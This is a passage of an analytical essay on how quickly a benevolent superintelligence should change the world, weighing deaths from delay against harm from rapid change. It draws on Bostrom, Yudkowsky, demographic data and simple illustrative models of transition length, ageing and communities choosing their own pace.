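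The 3 per cent figure depends on giving full weight to centuries far in the future. Bostrom also considers people who value each later year 3 per cent less than the one before. At that discount rate, life after the change would have to be worth about 56 per cent of life now. The change would still break even if the first 19 years after it were worth nothing and every later year were as good as a year today. If the AI could add only 20 years to the average life, and nobody discounted the future, life afterwards would have to be worth two thirds of life now.

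Some people would lose more than others from a delay. The old and the seriously ill may die before it ends, and people who are poor or miserable have less to lose from a change. Bostrom considers the prioritarian view that a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone worse off. He argues that this view favours earlier dates because people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger.

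Bostrom thinks the objection that an 85-year-old has already had a full life confuses age with the pain, loneliness and weakness that usually come with it now. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. His argument is most convincing for medicine. A sudden change in the economy could hurt poor people most, since losing a job is harder without savings. The same weighting might therefore favour slower economic change, unless the AI also provided for them.

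Bostrom also sees a danger that the change will be postponed again and again, much as a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may stand at the edge saying "not yet." A whole society could do this without anyone being inconsistent, if people lose their influence over the date before they become very old or very ill, and their replacements have decades to spare and their own reasons for waiting. He finds this more worrying when a single dominant actor controls the timing, as the AI would here.

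### What the comparison leaves out

All this compares acting now with never acting, but almost everyone who favours slow change wants the AI to act gradually. The paper considers delays, including a pause before deployment, mainly as a way to make the AI safer. Its basic timing model leaves out adaptation harm, so once the risk is zero, it gives no reason to wait even a day.

Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper mostly measures people's well-being, when it should also consider their preferences, and that it says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. Much of his anger is about the risk of extinction, which is absent if the superintelligence is benevolent, but his complaint about preferences remains, because people who would gain a thousand healthy years may still object to how they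 get them.

A commenter on the paper made a similar point, saying that people may want "to live in a world which they understand". Bostrom answered that AI could help a lot with this by explaining things better and perhaps by making people more intelligent. He added that most technology, and to some extent institutions, are already black boxes to most people, and that even highly educated people don't understand the most basic facts about how the universe works.

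He is right that people live comfortably with things they can't explain. Few phone owners could say how a phone works, but they manage because it does much the same thing every day. A rapidly changing world might be less predictable. Better explanations would help less if the courts, the currency and the neighbours' habits had changed again by the time someone learned them. Making people more intelligent would help them keep up, but that would also be a rapid change, and an especially delicate one. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the paper's numbers and says that factors it doesn't cover would matter to an overall judgement.

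### A simple model of gradual change

Comparing immediate with gradual change means weighing the harm from delay against the harm from having to adapt to sudden change. The model below is an illustration made for this report and doesn't come from Bostrom's paper.

Let D be the number of deaths a year, which is about 62 million at 170,000 a day. (The death rate of 1/40 in Bostrom's formula is unsuitable here because, although it gives the right average lifespan, it treats a child and a ninety-year-old as equally likely to die this year, and so implies about 200 million deaths in the first year of waiting.) Suppose the AI spreads its changes over T years, and deaths fall evenly from D a year to none. Total deaths during the transition are then the area of a triangle with height D and base T, which is D·T/2, so 310 million people would die during a ten-year transition.

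Suppose also that adaptation harm is c/T, measured in the number of deaths that would be equally bad. Here c is the harm that a one-year transition would do, and doubling the length halves the harm. The total cost is then

D·T/2 + c/T

and it is lowest when T = √(2c/D). At that point the two costs are equal. For ten years to be the best length, c must be 50 times D. In other words, a one-year transition would have to do as much harm as 50 years of deaths at the present rate, or about 3.1 billion deaths.

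Harm might fall faster than this as change slows down. If the harm is c/T², so that doubling the length of the transition cuts it to a quarter, the best T is the cube root of 4c/D. Ten years is then best only if a one-year transition would do as much harm as 250 years of present deaths.

| Best length of transition | Harm of a one-year transition, if harm is c/T | Harm of a one-year transition, if harm is c/T² |
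|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months of present deaths | 3 months of present deaths |
| 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 5 years | 12.5 years | about 31 years |
| 10 years | 50 years | 250 years |
| 20 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |

Even if a one-year transition were as bad as killing everyone alive, the best length would be only about 16 years in the first version of the model and 8 in the second. If a one-year transition were as bad as a million deaths, the best length in the first version would be about nine weeks. The model also assumes that an instant transition would be infinitely harmful, which biases the results towards slowness and means that an instant transition can never be the best option.

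Nobody knows how harm varies with speed, so a rougher test may be more useful. Lengthening the transition by one year results in another D/2 deaths, or about 31 million, however long it already is. The extra year is worthwhile only if it reduces adaptation harm by at least that much. Judging whether it could requires evidence from outside the model about how people have fared when their lives improved quickly.

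The model leaves out suffering that doesn't kill, in animals as well as people, which would make delay worse. It also counts every death as equally bad, although a person who dies just before the cure may lose far more years than someone who dies today with no cure coming. On the other hand, deaths would not fall quite to zero, because even at a life expectancy of 1,400 years about 6 million people would die each year. Harm might also depend on what changes, or disappear below some speed. Some harms could be permanent, such as people losing the habit of governing themselves, and would affect future generations too.

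The model's biggest simplification is that one number, T, sets the pace of every change. Deaths fall slowly only because the model assumes the AI improves medicine at the same pace as everything else. If the AI could prevent nine tenths of deaths on the first day and phase out the rest over ten years, the number of deaths during the transition would fall from 310 million to 31 million. If it could end all deaths from disease without changing anything else, delaying the other changes would lead to far fewer deaths still, and the model would be of very little use in deciding how fast to make them.

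### Whether the preference for slowness is a bias

People may prefer slow change partly because they are attached to things as they are. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things the same. They describe a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent wanted to keep what they had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 per cent wanted to keep their service and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

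The reversal test is a way to look for status quo bias. Someone who thinks that either raising or lowering some quantity would be bad has to explain why its present value happens to be the best one, since only a few values in a wide range could be. LessWrong's *Reversal test* applies this to the length of life. A person who thinks longer lives would be a mistake should either welcome shorter ones or have very good reasons for believing that people now live for about the right length of time.

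The test also applies to the pace of change. Someone who says medicine should improve no faster than it does today probably wouldn't want it to improve at half the speed either, so they would have to explain why a pace set by research budgets, wars and luck is just right. They might say that evolution fitted people for slow change, the kind of answer Bostrom and Ord accept for the ratio of heart size to body size. But human ancestors lived in a world that changed far more slowly than this one, so that answer would favour a pace well below today's.

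Most people who want the AI to go slowly think the best pace lies between today's and the fastest the AI could manage. Even curing every disease over ten years would be faster progress than anyone has ever seen. The test can't show that these people are wrong. Bostrom and Ord note that it is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best value.

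Bostrom and Ord also accept that the burdens of a transition can justify keeping things as they are. The United States might reasonably keep feet and pounds, even if metric units are better, because switching would be so expensive. Adaptation harm is also a transition burden, so the test leaves room for it. But they warn that people easily overstate such burdens when considering whether to raise human intelligence. Schools would need a new curriculum and some games would become too easy, but these would be one-time burdens, while the benefits would be permanent.

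The difficulty of a transition is a reason to go slowly only if going faster makes it worse. Rewriting pension law for people who don't age might take the same work whether the AI ended ageing this year or over the next ten, so that work is no reason to wait. Learning new customs may get harder with speed, since people who might manage well with one new set every ten years may give up if they have to learn ten sets in one year.

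Bostrom and Ord's second version of the test deals better with transition costs. They imagine that a poison gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, and that doctors make up for it with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before it came. It would be absurd to add more poison to keep things the same. So, they conclude, raising intelligence would have been good even without the poison.

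A similar story can test a preference for slow change. Suppose a harmless natural microbe is about to spread around the world and will end ageing and nearly all disease within a year. An AI that wanted this to take ten years would have to fight the microbe off and release it gradually, while hundreds of millions of people died. Hardly anyone would call such an AI benevolent. Now suppose the microbe would instead change everyone's emotions within a year, leaving people happier on average but very different. Many would want the AI to hold this microbe back, at least until they had decided whether to catch it.

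## Urgent relief first, deeper change later

A person might welcome a microbe that ends ageing but hold back one that rewrites everybody's emotions. An AI could similarly provide urgent relief from death, disease and severe suffering as fast as it could, while letting society and human minds change slowly. This policy is attractive because most deaths caused by delay would come from disease and ageing, while the best reasons to go slowly apply to changes in social rules and minds.

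### Emergency first aid

The idea appears briefly in the CEV paper. A reader asked Yudkowsky what would happen if the AI could predict people's wishes only by simulating them in so much detail that the simulations became people themselves. He answered that a ban on conscious simulations might make the AI worse at predicting any one person, but that it might still predict humanity as a whole. For example, it might be 99 per cent confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 per cent of people agreeing on something. He thought this might be enough for "emergency first aid", and guessed that people's wishes would be more likely to converge "the more obvious the necessity".

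On this view, the AI should meet urgent needs first because it can be surest that people want them met. Parents in Lagos and Oslo may want very different lives for their daughters, but none want them to die of meningitis. The AI would know much less about whether humanity wants a new form of marriage, so it would have a reason to wait even if fast change harmed nobody.

This reason has limits. A superintelligence might quickly work out what people want from marriage, and then ignorance would no longer be a reason to wait. Some urgent needs are also less obvious than meningitis. Ageing is the underlying cause of most deaths, but many people see it as a natural part of life, so the AI could be less sure that they would agree to end it. Yudkowsky also allows that people's wishes might be too chaotic to guide even first aid.

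### Preventing and steering

Yudkowsky's rules for weighing wishes would also lead an AI to move at two speeds, because they require less agreement to rule a future out than to bring one about. Ruling out a narrow set of futures leaves people free to choose almost any other, while steering humanity into a narrow set closes off nearly everything else. The rules also give opposition more weight than support, because Yudkowsky wants an agreement to be easier to break up than to create.

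In his example, there is an 80 per cent chance that people in the very distant future will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

An AI that followed these rules could stop an epidemic today, since hardly anyone would want it to continue. It would have to wait much longer before giving everyone a new family law, because too many people would prefer a different one.

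Some acts both prevent harm and steer the future. Ending ageing would prevent tens of millions of deaths a year, but it would also rule out every future in which people still grow old. Stopping an epidemic rules out very few futures, so ending ageing should need more agreement. It should need less agreement than imposing a constitution, though, because people who don't age could still live under almost any government or religion.

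The extra weight on opposition could even block urgent help. If a tenth of humanity had a strong, settled wish that nobody escape ageing, they might outweigh a majority who wanted a cure for muddled reasons. The AI could avoid much of this conflict by treating only people who ask. But the rules make it easier to stop the AI than to get it to act, which is a dangerous bias when 170,000 people die every day.

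### Problems worth keeping

A world without early death or agony would still have problems, and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, thinks it should. In *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?*, he agrees with the common worry that an AI could take all the joy and meaning out of life by giving everyone whatever they asked for. He guesses that a good future would end senseless death and keep a brief lapse of judgement from having horrific, irreversible consequences, but would still leave people with obstacles, real decisions and chances to fail. On this view, a climber shouldn't die from tying one bad knot, though a student who doesn't study should still fail the exam.

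A commenter on the essay distinguishes problems people want solved, such as cancer, from problems they enjoy solving. The commenter suspects that a problem is more absorbing when the stakes are high, and wonders whether a fully immersive simulation of the search for a cure could give people some of that feeling.

Soares asks which problems an AI should solve at all, and his answer doesn't depend on timing. Exams and failed businesses would presumably continue forever. The essay therefore supports quick relief from death and disaster, but it gives little reason to delay a better form of government, which wouldn't end an emergency or remove a challenge that anyone enjoys.

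Pain is harder to sort, because some of it is useful. In *Serious Stories*, an essay from January 2009, Yudkowsky asks whether people who wouldn't want to read stories about a world without pain would want to live in one. He thinks Pearce is very probably right that technology could abolish suffering, but he prefers "the path of courage", which would remove only the pain that grinds people down and destroys their minds. People would keep the pain that warns them to take a finger out of the fire, and the pain of breaking up with a lover. They would also become stronger, so the remaining pain would frighten them less.

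People who never felt severe pain might find a speck of dust in the eye as unbearable as severe pain is now. Yudkowsky guesses that this is avoidable, because he has never heard that people born unable to feel pain find a shortage of pleasure intolerable. This is weak evidence, since he is reporting an impression and such people are unusual in other ways.

It is also hard to say which pain is unbearable. One commenter told Yudkowsky that pain was either all tolerable or all intolerable, and asked whether experiments had shown that pain destroys minds. The AI could leave much of this judgment to the patient, who knows better than anyone when she can't take any more.

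Yudkowsky admits he may prefer the path of courage only because it is closer to the world he knows. Children who had never known cancer or slavery would not feel that the world had already changed enough, and they might want to end heartbreak too. He asks whether there would be any point in delaying that last step, and answers, "I don't know." One possible reason to delay is that those children could judge that step with experience nobody has today. The delay would then need to last only until they grew up, perhaps 20 or 30 years.

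### Bostrom's pause

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom also recommends two speeds, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks developers should move quickly until they have an AI capable of transforming the world, then perhaps pause to make it safe before fully deploying it. Once the system exists, researchers can test it and get its help, so he expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. After that, progress would slow for several years and then almost stop. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years, because waiting longer would lose more lives to ordinary deaths than the added safety would save.

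Bostrom uses the phrase to recommend a pause for safety, which a reliably benevolent AI would not need. The phrase also sounds like advice to give people time to adapt, but he doesn't mean it that way. His pause would delay most of the AI's medical help, whereas an AI that put urgent relief first would begin with medicine.

Another part of the paper does support that order. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years, even without the AI. Waiting 50 years to deploy the AI would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now (five years at today's rate plus 45 years at a tenth of it is equivalent to 9.5 years at today's rate). Similarly, an AI that had already ended disease and ageing could make all other changes slowly while far fewer people died.

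People who are safe and healthy can still lose good years by waiting for a better world. Bostrom also models a fall in the yearly death rate to 1 in 1,400 before deployment. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, this lengthens the best pause, but not dramatically. Even if people stopped dying altogether, he thinks it could be best to deploy the AI without an extremely long delay, provided that it would make life much better and that safety kept improving.

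### If nobody grew old

The hardest case for this position is ageing, because ending it would be urgent relief and a vast social change at the same time.

The AI couldn't avoid the difficulty by curing diseases and leaving ageing alone. Max More's *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer* reports that curing cancer would add only about 3.5 years to life expectancy. Eliminating cancer, diabetes and all cardiovascular disease would raise it to about 90, since people who escape one disease of old age soon die of another. The problem is also growing. According to Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024), 17 per cent of deaths in 1995 were of people aged 80 or over, and the share should pass half by the late 2050s.

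Ending ageing would change death rates more than any society has experienced. Brookings' *Coping with Methuselah* puts the yearly fall in death rates at roughly 0.6 per cent. The AI might cut them by nine tenths almost at once, which would take about 380 years at that pace.

Overpopulation is a common worry. The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, expect births to stay at around 135 million a year for two decades. The figures below combine this number of births with a population of 8.3 billion and Bostrom's death rate for people who don't age.

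| | Today | Without ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Births a year | 135 million | 135 million |
| Deaths a year | 62 million | 6 million |
| Growth a year | 73 million (0.9 per cent) | 129 million (1.6 per cent) |

With the cure, the world would reach 10.3 billion people in about 16 years instead of about 60. That is quick, though the population grew faster in the late 1960s, at about 2 per cent a year. After ten years there would be about 560 million more people than without the cure, or roughly 6 per cent, nearly all of them people it had saved.

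If births and life expectancy stay constant, a population eventually settles at the number of births a year multiplied by life expectancy. With 135 million births a year and a life expectancy of 1,400 years, that would be 189 billion people. Reaching that total would take many centuries, and the population in 2100 would still be under 18 billion.

Births may fall well before then. According to the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024), women have 2.3 children on average, and more than half of countries are below the 2.1 that would keep a population constant. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate in *Terra Incognita* (2026) that the world as a whole has probably fallen below replacement level. If couples averaged 1.5 children, each generation would be three quarters the size of the last. A hundred people would have 75 children, 56 grandchildren and so on, but never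 more than 300 descendants in total, even if nobody died.

*Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (Gavrilov and Gavrilova, 2010) modelled how radical life extension would affect the population of Sweden, which was about 9 million in 2005. It projected that the population would grow by no more than 22 per cent over a century even with life extension, and would shrink by a third without it.

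These results could change if people also stayed fertile. A woman who had one child every hundred years would have 14 in an average life. An ageless society would eventually need very few births or much more room, but it would have decades to choose between them.

Inheritance would change much sooner. A woman of 50 who expected to inherit her parents' house within ten years would have to wait about 2,100 years, on average, for both of them to die. Early fortunes would also last. At a return of 2 per cent a year, someone who invested 50 years before her neighbour invested the same sum would stay about 2.7 times as rich as long as neither withdrew any money. Death now breaks up many such fortunes. A wealth tax could do the same, though the rich would have good reason to fight it.

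Careers could stall. If people work for 40 years, retirement frees about one post in 40 each year. If only death freed posts, one in 1,400 would open each year, and a young judge might wait centuries for a seat on a higher court. Many people would get bored and leave, and employers could introduce fixed terms. But governments have hardly begun to plan for anything like this. A study quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence* (2015) found that official forecasts allowed for at most about ten extra years of life expectancy.

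Leaders who never die are a more serious problem. Elections and term limits would still remove democratic leaders, but many dictators leave office only when they die. Old opinions could last too. If ageing had ended in 1800, most of that year's slave owners would still be alive. Some would have changed their minds about slavery in two centuries, but reformers could not have counted on outliving the rest.

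Most of this isn't adaptation harm, so a slower cure would do little about it. A dictator with a thousand years ahead of him is a danger whether the cure comes this year or in ten years. Delay would help only if people used the time to remove him or change the rules, and each year of delay would lead to about 56 million deaths. A woman might be disappointed about her parents' house, but few daughters would ask an AI to let their mothers die when they otherwise would have.

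### Cushioning the effects

The best reply to these difficulties is that the AI could provide the cure at once and soften its social effects. It could build houses for people who no longer expect to inherit one, supply food for the extra half billion people, and make up the shortfall in pensions. Laws and customs would stay the same, and nobody would have to get used to much.

But extra goods wouldn't free a seat on a court or get rid of a dictator. To fix problems like these, the AI might have to limit how long people hold office, break up old fortunes, or restrict births. It would then be governing a large part of society, which was supposed to change slowly and by people's own choice. It could refuse to treat dictators, but then it would be choosing which rulers die, and every other ruler would know it. It couldn't stay out of politics either, because its cure would have made the dictators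 more dangerous.

Perhaps the AI should prevent only a few outcomes that nearly everyone would reject, such as one man ruling a country by force for a thousand years, and not steer society beyond that. It could leave people to write their own rules on terms of office, inheritance and births, since most effects of the cure would build up slowly enough for them to do so. The AI would still be using political power, though much less than if it wrote the rules itself, and it could give up that power once people had their own rules.

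The ratings below are rough judgements. Those for the last four changes apply to a world where the AI has already dealt with death, disease and extreme pain, and nobody is poor.

| Change | Cost of delay | Likely adaptation harm | Pace under this position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing infections and cancer | Very high | Very low | At once |
| Ending unbearable pain | Very high | Low, if other feelings stay the same | At once |
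| Ending ageing | Very high, at tens of millions of deaths a year | Moderate, and mostly decades away | At once, with cushioning |
| Making food, energy and housing cheap | High for the poor | Low to moderate | Fast |
| Replacing most paid work | Low | High | Slow |
| Rewriting family law, property and government | Low, except for rules as harmful as slavery | High | Slow, with the same exception |
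| Raising everyone's intelligence | Low to moderate | Very high | Slow |
| Removing grief and all lesser pain | Moderate | Very high | Slow, if at all |

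## Letting people and communities choose their own speed

People differ greatly in how much change they want, but sorting changes into fast and slow still sets the same speed for everyone. A man may want his grief removed tomorrow, while his sister wants to keep hers for life. The AI could instead make each improvement available as soon as it is safe and let people adopt it when they feel ready, or never.

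Letting people choose their own speed would avoid much of the harm caused by delay. A patient who wants a cure could have it today, even if half her neighbors would rather wait. It might also reduce the harm caused by having to adapt too quickly, since people have some idea of how much change they can handle, and cautious people could see how a change turned out for others before trying it.

But some changes, and some refusals, only work for a group, so communities as well as individuals would need to choose their speed. A woman can't live under a new property law by herself, for example, or bring up her children in a place without advertising unless her neighbours want the same thing.

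### Many communities under shared rules

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) describes a world of small, very different nations in which people move to whichever suits them. By his account, several people invented the idea. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose version is usually called the "framework for utopia", saw it as the culmination of libertarian principles. The blogger Mencius Moldbug reached it from conservative principles, and Alexander from liberal ones. People with such different politics can agree on it because it lets each community decide most of what they disagree about.

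Those communities could differ in how fast they change as well as in their laws. One might keep the technology of 1950, while another tried every invention the week it appeared. If people differ enough, a choice of speeds would suit them better than any single speed.

The plan needs a central authority, which Alexander calls UniGov. According to *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a later essay that builds on his, UniGov's one narrow job is to make every society respect the right of exit, because without that right a society could enslave its members or oppress its minorities. A benevolent superintelligence would presumably do UniGov's job.

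To make the right to leave a community usable, the AI would have to ensure that people know other places exist, have money for the journey, and can find a community that will accept them. It would also have to prevent aggression, because a right to leave is of little use to people whose neighbours have conquered them. It would have to restrain the fastest-changing communities in particular, since a careless laboratory in one of them could start an epidemic in the slowest. And it would have to protect children, who can't leave on their own.

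Even then, leaving might be very hard. A community can teach its members that outsiders are unclean, or that anyone who leaves is dead to her parents. The AI could pay for her journey and find her a house, but it couldn't replace the parents she lost by leaving.

### Alicorn's complaint

Alicorn (2012) says in *Local Ordinances of Fun* that several of Yudkowsky's 31 laws of fun would make her miserable. Her only response to the law that future improvements should come as a surprise was a long scream. She also objected to the law that people should do things by their own strength, because she might want to play the flute now and not get round to whittling one until "century seventeen". If an AI could help her but made her struggle instead, she would resent it as she resented busywork at school.

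She didn't offer a better list, because she doubted anyone could write one that would satisfy everybody. People who wanted something the list ruled out would also know that somebody had decided to rule it out. She could accept a scary utopia, but thought a disappointing one would be terribly sad.

When a commenter told Alicorn that she was "something of an anomaly", another, AdeleneDawner, replied that people who are anomalous in some direction aren't rare. For example, if each of the 31 laws suits 95 per cent of people, and disliking one law makes nobody more or less likely to dislike another, only about 20 per cent of people would be happy with all 31. People also differ in the pace of change that suits them. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, another commenter, pointed out that tastes for novelty vary widely, so a future that ignored this would leave some people overwhelmed or bored.

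Vladimir Nesov replied that Yudkowsky never meant the laws as rules for an AI to enforce. He said the essays teach readers to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias, and that programmers should give an AI a way of working out the rules rather than the rules themselves. This defends Yudkowsky well, but Alicorn had said she was using his list only as an example of such lists. Another commenter, RolfAndreassen, argued that a utopia needn't give people everything they want. Someone answered that it should then at least give them something better.

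Pavitra raised the harder problem that if different people live under different rules, some higher rule must still decide who gets which. "Let everyone choose" is one such rule, and it may not be the best. Will Sawin suggested that the world could adapt its rules to individuals without the individuals choosing them. An AI that knew Alicorn well could give her a life with no surprises. This would meet her complaint that other people's rules don't fit her, but the AI would have chosen her speed for her.

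### Why Yudkowsky would not start with individuals

Yudkowsky had faced a similar problem in the CEV paper, where he had to explain why the AI should look for what humanity's extrapolated wishes have in common instead of giving each person what that person would want. He answers that granting wishes individually would make sense as a final arrangement but not as a starting point.

Before an AI can serve individuals separately, someone has to decide who counts as an individual and how far one person's wishes may affect another's life. If the programmers decide this, they have to get it exactly right on the first try. Nobody could correct them later, because each person's wishes would have power only within the limits the programmers had set. An AI that starts from humanity's shared wishes avoids this problem. It can hand power over to individuals if people would want it to, and Yudkowsky calls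 this move from collective to individual "a one-way hatch". It can also decide whether chimpanzees should be citizens.

A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, though her parents expect her to. An AI that extrapolated only from what was in her own mind might help her become something that isn't human. Yudkowsky thinks most people would be horrified by this, though he allows that a distant civilisation might see nothing wrong with it.

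The reader whose worry about consent prompted "Take it sloooow" was a libertarian who opposed imposing anyone's wishes on others. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose his libertarianism on humankind. But he admitted that if libertarianism is correct, his design is wrong even so. He would have started with individuals if an individual system could later become a collective one but not the reverse. He also guessed that humanity would replace his starting procedure with a system that had a bill of rights. He refused to write one himself because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

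The hatch may be harder to use than he suggests. A majority with power over everyone might keep that power, and some of its actions, such as altering everybody's mind, might be impossible to undo. Still, he argues only against permanently building individual choice into the AI's design. His argument allows the AI to let people choose their own speed from the first day, as long as humanity can change the policy if it works badly.

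### Options that harm people who refuse them

Yudkowsky's *Harmful Options* (2008) argues that offering people more choices can hurt them even when they are free to decline, though it wouldn't hurt a perfectly rational agent. Losing something hurts people about two to two and a half times as much as gaining it pleases them. Someone who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen gives up thirteen others, so she may enjoy it less than if the menu had listed only two.

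This effect may be small. A commenter linked to a summary of research that found no significant harm from having more options. Yudkowsky has a better argument, which requires only one extra option. He imagines a video game with an always-visible corridor that bypasses every enemy and lets the player collect all the rewards on the way to the end of the level. A player who never used it might still enjoy the game less, knowing that each fight was unnecessary. Another commenter had seen this happen in *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, where players can avoid almost every obstacle by crawling through the ventilation system.

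A community that stays slow for the sake of challenge would still have an easier life within reach. Its members might grow their own food while knowing that the AI would deliver dinner to anyone who asked, and farming might come to feel like a hobby. They could ask the AI never to mention the offer, or to make them wait a year before accepting it, but they would still know about it. That might not matter much, since people enjoy running marathons even when they could take a bus. Even if it did matter, preserving a sense of challenge would be a poor reason to keep a cure from people who want it.

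### Temptation and locks

Other options are dangerous because people might accept them. In *Devil's Offers*, an essay from the same series, Yudkowsky discusses John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, where helpful superintelligences offer people overwhelming temptations, including changes to their own minds, and one moment of weakness is enough to ruin a life. Yudkowsky had once believed that a benevolent superintelligence should offer people lots of options and do as they asked. He later decided he had believed this partly because it was easy to convince others of it.

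Long lives would make constant temptation much more dangerous. Suppose a person has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of giving in to an irreversible offer. Over 50 years, the chance that she gives in is about 5 per cent. Over 1,400 years, the average lifespan in Bostrom's calculation, it is about 75 per cent.

Yudkowsky's remedy in *31 Laws of Fun* is to put difficult locks on dangerous options. A person who wanted to edit her own brain would have to learn neuroscience and build the tools herself, rather than ask the AI or buy a kit. For the most dangerous changes, she would have to do the original science too, because the AI might forbid textbooks on the subject.

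One commenter complained that people would then have to make every mistake themselves instead of learning from other people's. Yudkowsky called this a fair comment and said he was used to AI research, where beginners fail completely and so do no harm. Another reader observed that making a change is easier to learn than repairing one that has gone wrong. Skill is also different from good judgement, so a brilliant but reckless student might open the lock years before her sensible neighbour. Locks would therefore let people change only as fast as their talent allowed. Using them for medicine would be cruel, since few dying patients have time to learn the pharmacology they would need to unlock a treatment.

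A waiting period would be fairer because it wouldn't favour the clever, and it would stop most decisions made in a bad moment. A commenter suggested that someone who wanted a drastic change should have to keep choosing it for ten continuous hours, or even for a tenth of her life.

The economist James Miller preferred the novel's "Werewolf Contracts", in which a person appoints a guardian who may use force to keep her from addictions and other harmful changes to her mind. Yudkowsky asked what right her past self had to coerce her future self, and whether a Christian could authorise the Church to convert him back if he lost his faith. If the law would not enforce such a contract, he argued, it must already rest on a judgment about which states of mind are bad, so it might as well forbid those directly. Miller answered that he would almost certainly be less rational at some point in the future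 than he was now, and that nobody could list all the bad situations in advance. His contract makes most sense for brief lapses, and is more troubling when the person wants to break it because, after years of thought, she disagrees with her earlier self.

### Neighbours who move faster

Someone who refuses a change may still have to live with its effects. If every employer in a city starts to expect an enhanced memory, people there can still refuse one, but they may struggle to find work, much as someone without a phone might today.

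Separate communities would help, but the differences between them would grow. If a fast city and a slow town start with equal incomes, and the city's rises by 7 per cent a year and the town's by 2 per cent, the city's income will be about 11 times the town's after 50 years. The town might lose its doctors and its most ambitious young people. In the past, a country in that position might also have feared invasion, and many societies probably adopted industry and modern armies largely because their rivals had them.

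An AI that kept the peace and guaranteed everyone a decent income would remove the worst of this pressure. Slow people could then stay slow without starving or losing a war, though they might still lose status. *31 Laws of Fun* warns that most people dislike being overshadowed, and that humans shouldn't have to compete on a level field with vastly superior minds. Some of those minds might be people they grew up with. A slow town could hold its own chess tournaments and elect its own mayor, so that its residents competed with equals. But communities can't decide separately about the climate or who may settle Mars. If the fast communities understood such questions far better, slow voters would have to trust them or block proposals they couldn't understand.

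### Children, and minds nobody has tried

Children don't choose the speed of the community they are born into. A girl could miss a treatment or an education she would later have wanted if her community is slow, or have her mind altered before she is old enough to object if it is fast. The AI could require every community to treat children's illnesses, teach them about life elsewhere and postpone permanent changes to their minds until they are adults. Yudkowsky considers a similar rule for a future society, under which a six-year-old would have to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to become next.

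Some parents would say that such rules destroy their way of life, and they might be partly right, because it is harder to raise children to be content with little change if they learn at school what they are missing. Some choices also have no neutral age. If a mental enhancement works only when it begins at five, waiting until eighteen means refusing it.

Adults have a similar difficulty with their own minds. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience "transformative" if a person can't properly imagine it beforehand and it changes what she cares about. Having a first child is a familiar example. A woman deciding whether to triple her intelligence can't know what it would be like or rely on her present tastes, because the change might replace them. She can ask people who have done it, but they may be no better judges than Peer was of his table legs, since the change may have replaced their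 tastes too.

Even a temporary trial helps only if she comes back. Suppose that after a month her altered self refuses to return. If the AI respects her refusal, the change isn't temporary. If it changes her back by force, it is enforcing a Werewolf Contract against someone who may understand the question better than the woman who signed it. Even if she does come back, she may remember loving a new kind of music but no longer be able to hear what was good about it. People already make transformative choices, such as becoming parents, without such trials, and few would want to ban them from doing so. The limits of trials are one more reason for small steps, but they don't show that anyone else could choose better for her.

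### A village that refuses the cure

Imagine a village of 1,000 people across the river from a town of the same size. The AI offers both places a treatment that ends ageing and makes old bodies young again. The town accepts. The village refuses, because its farms pass to the children when the parents die, and most villagers want to keep living that way. Any villager may cross the river and take the treatment at any time, but they can't move back afterwards.

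To keep the sums simple, suppose that everyone in the village lives to exactly 80, that both places have 12.5 births a year, that people in the town die at the rate of 1 in 1,400 a year, and that at first nobody moves. After two generations, or 60 years, the two places would look like this:

| | Village | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths over 60 years | 750 | about 60 |
| Population after 60 years | 1,000 | about 1,700 |
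| Survivors who were adults when the offer came | about 25 | about 740 |

For the first few years the river makes little difference. Elena, who is 50, stays in the village, while her twin sister Rosa lives in the town. At 75 Elena has a weak heart. In her mother's time nobody would have asked why she was dying, but now her daughter asks every week why she won't cross the river. The offer has turned her death into a decision she has to defend. She dies at 80. Rosa, who now looks younger than Elena's daughter, comes to the funeral.

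Elena's grandson Pablo was born in the year of the vote and never had a say. The AI makes sure his school teaches him about the town. At 20 he can leave, though he would then outlive nearly everyone he grew up with. He loses little by staying, because few people die young and he can still take the treatment at 60. Many villagers might plan to do that. The farms would pass to the children when their parents crossed the river, and the village would survive as a place where people spend the first part of a very long life.

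If a share *s* of each generation leaves a village before having children, couples who stay need 2/(1 − *s*) children on average to keep the village the same size. That is 2.5 children if a fifth leave and 4 if half do.

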